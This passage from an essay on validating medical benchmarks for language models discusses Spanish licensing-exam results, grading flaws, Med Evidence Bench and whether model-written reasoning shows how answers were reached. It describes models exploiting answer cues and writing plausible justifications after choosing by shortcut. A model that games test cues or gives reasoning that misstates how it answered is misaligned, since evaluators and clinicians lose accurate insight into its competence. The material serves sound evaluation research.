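The 71.2% may overstate how well the models answered image questions without the images, because it leaves out ten nursing image questions that had no data on candidates' answers. Totals reported elsewhere in the study imply that GPT-5.2, at high effort with the neutral prompt, got at most one of the ten right. If the other configurations did about as badly, accuracy on all 34 questions with missing images was around 50%. That is still twice the guessing rate, but some of the questions may have included enough text to be answered fairly without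 the image.

#### What the researchers conclude

García-Hidalgo and colleagues use the four steps of Kane's validity framework to limit their claims. They consider the scoring sound, because they compared each recorded answer with the official key. It is uncertain how far the results generalize, because they ran each configuration only once and all four exams share a format. They did not test clinical performance, and they don't treat the scores as grounds for letting a model make decisions.

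They therefore warn against treating a model's high score as the same evidence of competence as a person's. They do not claim that the exams are invalid for human candidates or that the models used shortcuts. They did not test for memorisation, and they note that recent questions may resemble older ones in the training data.

### What experts can and cannot check

Expert reviewers are good at finding wrong labels and missing information. In the Spanish study, faculty agreed with the official key on 97.0% of medicine questions but only 88.1% of psychology questions. Because some of the disagreements may reflect faulty questions, small differences between models that score above 90% in psychology mean little.

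Experts are less likely to notice shortcuts. Physicians praised the questions about the invented Glianorex, for example, although models could answer most of them without the textbooks they were based on. Messick argues that professional judgement of a test's content is not enough, and that researchers also need evidence that people answer using the intended processes.

A better use of experts is to have one group of clinicians answer the questions with the abstracts and another group answer them without. If the first group did only slightly better, the questions would be a poor test of reading, however well they were written. PubMedQA's published human scores don't allow this comparison because both annotators had the abstract. The radiologists' scores in the chest X-ray audit don't allow it either, because the radiologists had the films.

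Grading also needs checking. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 open medical benchmarks and found that graders sometimes marked correct answers wrong because of their format. Even GPT-5.1 occasionally wrote a paragraph when the prompt called for a short answer. Their revised grading program for multiple-choice questions accepts the option's letter, its text or both, and tries to allow for negation. Similarly, a yes-or-no grader that searches for the word "no" could count "There is no doubt that it works" as a "no".

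Warner and colleagues used language models to grade open-ended answers. They note that some of these models have enough medical knowledge to correct a poor reference answer, which they consider both a benefit and a problem. This could be a serious problem in a test of reading. If a trial found no benefit from an effective drug, the grading model might mark "no benefit" wrong because that answer conflicts with the wider literature.

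### A benchmark that begins with its construct

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) define their construct more carefully than most developers do. Their Med Evidence Bench is meant to measure evidence-based clinical reasoning, which they divide into two abilities. *Evidence application* means using a medical rule correctly when the question is explicit and all the necessary facts are present. *Evidence activation* also requires the model to notice a problem in the patient's data that nobody has pointed out.

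The benchmark has 1,536 items in Chinese, at three levels:

| Level | Items | Range of scores for ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines | 319 | 97.5% to 99.7% |
| Short cases with an explicit question | 852 | 29.2% to 65.8% |
| Real laboratory reports with no stated problem | 365 | 18.2% to 44.7% |

Physicians broke the expected answers into 6,411 criteria. Each criterion that contains a medical claim links to a passage in a guideline or other approved source, and physicians checked that the source applied to the patient. Anyone who disputes a score can therefore inspect the basis for it.

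A language model grades the open-ended answers. On 1,296 individual judgements, its macro-F1 against the majority view of three physicians was 0.930, while individual physicians averaged 0.904 against their colleagues. Agreement was lower on whether a model had applied the evidence correctly, which is close to the core of what the benchmark is meant to measure.

Med Evidence Bench includes no shortcut control that withholds or changes the evidence. Zhao and colleagues did not run the models without the patient's details, train a classifier on the questions or alter the cases to reverse the correct answers. However, they tested whether longer answers score higher by asking two models for concise, ordinary and detailed replies. Scores rose by about 5.8 percentage points per additional 1,000 characters. Adjusting for length did not change the ranking on laboratory reports and changed it only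 slightly on the short cases.

Models score low on the two harder levels, so shortcuts can account for fewer points there than on a benchmark where models score 95%. Models may still earn some points without careful reading, since common advice, such as repeating an abnormal test, could receive credit in many cases. Removing the laboratory report would leave almost nothing to answer, so a better control would change one value enough to cross a diagnostic threshold. A model that uses the report should then change its conclusion.

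Some of the difficulty may also be unrelated to the construct. On the laboratory reports, models earned on average 77.0% of the points for identifying relevant information but only 16.5% of those for matching it to evidence. To earn the matching points, a model had to state the relevant rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. Zhao and colleagues consider naming sources a legitimate part of evidence-based reasoning, but they acknowledge that a model could reach the right conclusion and still lose these points. Asking for sources in the prompt would show how much of the low score came from not asking for them.

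### Can a model's written reasoning count as evidence?

Psychologists often ask people to think aloud to study how they reach their answers. Cronbach and Meehl recommend observing people as they take a test, and Messick adds eye movements and response times. Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, note that professional testing standards now treat such data as a separate source of validity evidence. A model's written reasoning looks like an easy equivalent of thinking aloud, and Alaa and colleagues suggest checking whether it agrees with the reasoning of expert clinicians.

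Models can write convincing reasoning about evidence they never received, as Asadi and colleagues found with medical images. A clinician who approved such an explanation would be judging whether it was medically plausible, which doesn't show where the answer came from.

The Spanish study has the same limitation. Claude Opus reviewed GPT-5.2's explanations for 238 correct answers and rated 92.4% of them faithful. It classified 59.2% as mainly factual recall and 35.3% as clinical reasoning, and found a test-taking trick in only one explanation. But Claude Sonnet's ratings of faithfulness agreed only moderately with those of Opus (0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and no clinician checked either model's ratings. García-Hidalgo and colleagues accept that the ratings describe the text of the explanations, not how GPT-5.2 reached its answers. Zhao and colleagues also decline to treat their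 step-by-step scoring as evidence of a model's internal reasoning.

A model's written reasoning is more useful for detecting a shortcut than for ruling one out. DeepSeek-V3 wrote that it had chosen an answer about the Glianorex because the answer looked the most "constructed", which is a good reason to suspect a cue in the options. The absence of such remarks is much weaker evidence against a shortcut, since a model can choose the longest option and then write a medical justification for it.

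Specific details are better evidence that a model used the abstract than fluent prose is. If a model answers the statin question by quoting rates of 16% and 33%, the numbers probably came from the abstract, unless it had memorised the study. But the "yes" could still have come from the drug's reputation, with the numbers added afterwards.

Researchers can test this by swapping the two rates in the abstract and revising any sentences that describe the result to match. If the model quotes the new figures correctly and changes its answer to "no", its explanation and answer follow the evidence. If it quotes the new figures but still answers "yes", it has processed the numbers without basing its answer on them. If it quotes the original figures, it is probably recalling the published study.
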